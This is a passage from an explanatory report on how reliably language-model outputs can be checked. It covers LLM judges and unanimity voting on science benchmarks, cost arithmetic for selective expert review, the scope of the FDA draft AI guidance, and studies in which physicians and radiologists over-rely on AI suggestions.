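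The results varied by subject. In mathematics, 76.7% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 27.6% of the rest. In physics, the figures were only 33.3% and 18.8%. In engineering, high-confidence answers were right less often than the rest (5 of 16, compared with 5 of 9), but 25 questions are too few to conclude much.

A weaker pair of models, Sonnet and Haiku, failed more clearly on HLE, where 15.2% of their high-confidence answers were right, compared with about 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. They describe the disappearance of the accuracy gap as a warning that needs no answer key. However, calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right, so a scientist with new questions would see only a list of answers marked as high-confidence.

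A simpler method did at least as well on GPQA Diamond. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and trusted only unanimous answers. Sonnet was unanimous on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, though this method took eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods made somewhat different mistakes, so using both helped. Of the 107 answers that passed both tests, 96.3% were right.

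### How many errors would selective review miss?

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 outputs from a model, 10% of which are wrong, and an expert reads only the outputs that a judge flags. The judge performs as well as Fable 5 did on the Durham team's physics solutions, with a sensitivity of 0.726 and a specificity of 0.961.

- Errors flagged: 100 × 0.726 ≈ 73
- Errors missed: 100 − 73 = 27
- Sound outputs flagged: 900 × (1 − 0.961) ≈ 35
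- Total flags: 73 + 35 = 108

At 20 minutes per output, the expert would need 36 hours to check the flagged outputs and 333 hours to check all of them. At $300 an hour, checking only the flagged outputs would cost about $11,000 instead of $100,000. If the expert recognised every flagged error, the share of wrong outputs would fall from 10% to about 3%.

Whether 27 missed errors are acceptable depends on the use. They may not matter much in a reading list, but one of them could be dangerous in a list of drug doses. The number could be higher if many of the errors are in responses that reach the right answer, since the judges in the Durham test found only about half of those errors.

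Disagreement between experts adds to the work. If two reviewers disagreed as often as the doctoral students who re-graded the physics tests (29%), they would disagree on 31 of the 108 flagged outputs, and a third reviewer would have to settle those. The total would be 247 reviews, or about 82 hours.

The laboratory also needs to estimate how many errors the judge misses, which it cannot do by reading only flagged outputs. The expert could read a random 100 of the 892 unflagged outputs as well. If the judge is performing as expected, about three of these would be wrong. Finding ten would be a strong sign that it is doing worse.

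### Rules for AI evidence about drugs

A regulator is in a better position than researchers to insist on such checks. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What to Provide*, the guidance proposes seven steps for establishing whether a model's output is credible. The assessment concerns one "context of use", meaning the particular job the model does, and depends on the risk of relying on the model for that job.

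Suppose a company uses a language model to find possible side effects in doctors' notes. The model's omissions will probably do little harm if a physician also reads every note. But if the model's list is the only evidence about side effects, the same omissions could hide a serious danger, so the company should require much stronger proof that the model works. A single accuracy score would not reflect this difference in risk.

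The FDA's draft guidance on artificial intelligence covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after a drug goes on sale. But it applies only where a model produces information to support a regulatory decision about safety, effectiveness or quality, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply if a hallucinated mechanism led a company to pursue the wrong compound. It also addresses companies and would not govern how FDA staff use Elsa.

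In July 2026, the US health department still labelled the FDA document a draft on its website. The department also warns there that the guidance documents it lists do not have the force of law. Companies can therefore treat the framework only as a guide to what the agency may want to see.

The framework also depends on how a company measures its model's errors. A company could follow all seven steps and still submit a misleading report if a language-model judge gave high scores to fluent but wrong answers, as EvaluatorGPT did for the system compared with ChemCrow. For high-risk uses, it would make sense to ask how often the judge agreed with experts and how many errors it missed.

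### When experts trust the machine too much

Most of these safeguards end with review by an expert, who may be swayed by the output. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant, and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

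The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No comparison group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the corrections may have come simply from thinking about the question again.

The physicians' view of the sources made a large difference when they and CORA disagreed:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
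|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the sources was usually reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians thought the sources supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But this trust also made CORA's remaining errors more persuasive. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

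Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers seemed to have support, so the apparent support may not have caused the changes. A physician who already doubted their own answer might have read the sources more generously. With only 23 cases, the 35% is also imprecise (95% interval 17% to 53%).

These physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, as is commonly suggested, but many still abandoned correct answers. A laboratory could also have a second expert, who has not seen the model's output, review every case where the first expert switched. In this study, that would have meant reviewing at least 133 of the 736 decisions (18%).

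Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong, and on those, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

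Working conditions also affect how well people check an AI's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure appeared to strengthen the influence of an AI's estimate on pathologists judging how much of a tissue sample was tumour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An expert with 108 flagged outputs to review faces both problems, because agreeing with a model takes seconds and redoing its analysis may take an hour.

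Showing experts more of a model's work may not help them much in catching its errors. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a tool-using model, whose steps physicians could verify, with one that only reasoned. The rate of distrust in correct output was 4.6% for the tool-using model and 52.9% for the other. The rate of trust in incorrect output differed much less, at 23.9% and 27.4%. The visible steps seem to have made physicians more willing to accept correct answers without making them much better at rejecting incorrect ones.

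A cardiology trial was more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. The researchers found that cardiologists working with AMIE usually identified its hallucinations and made fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.
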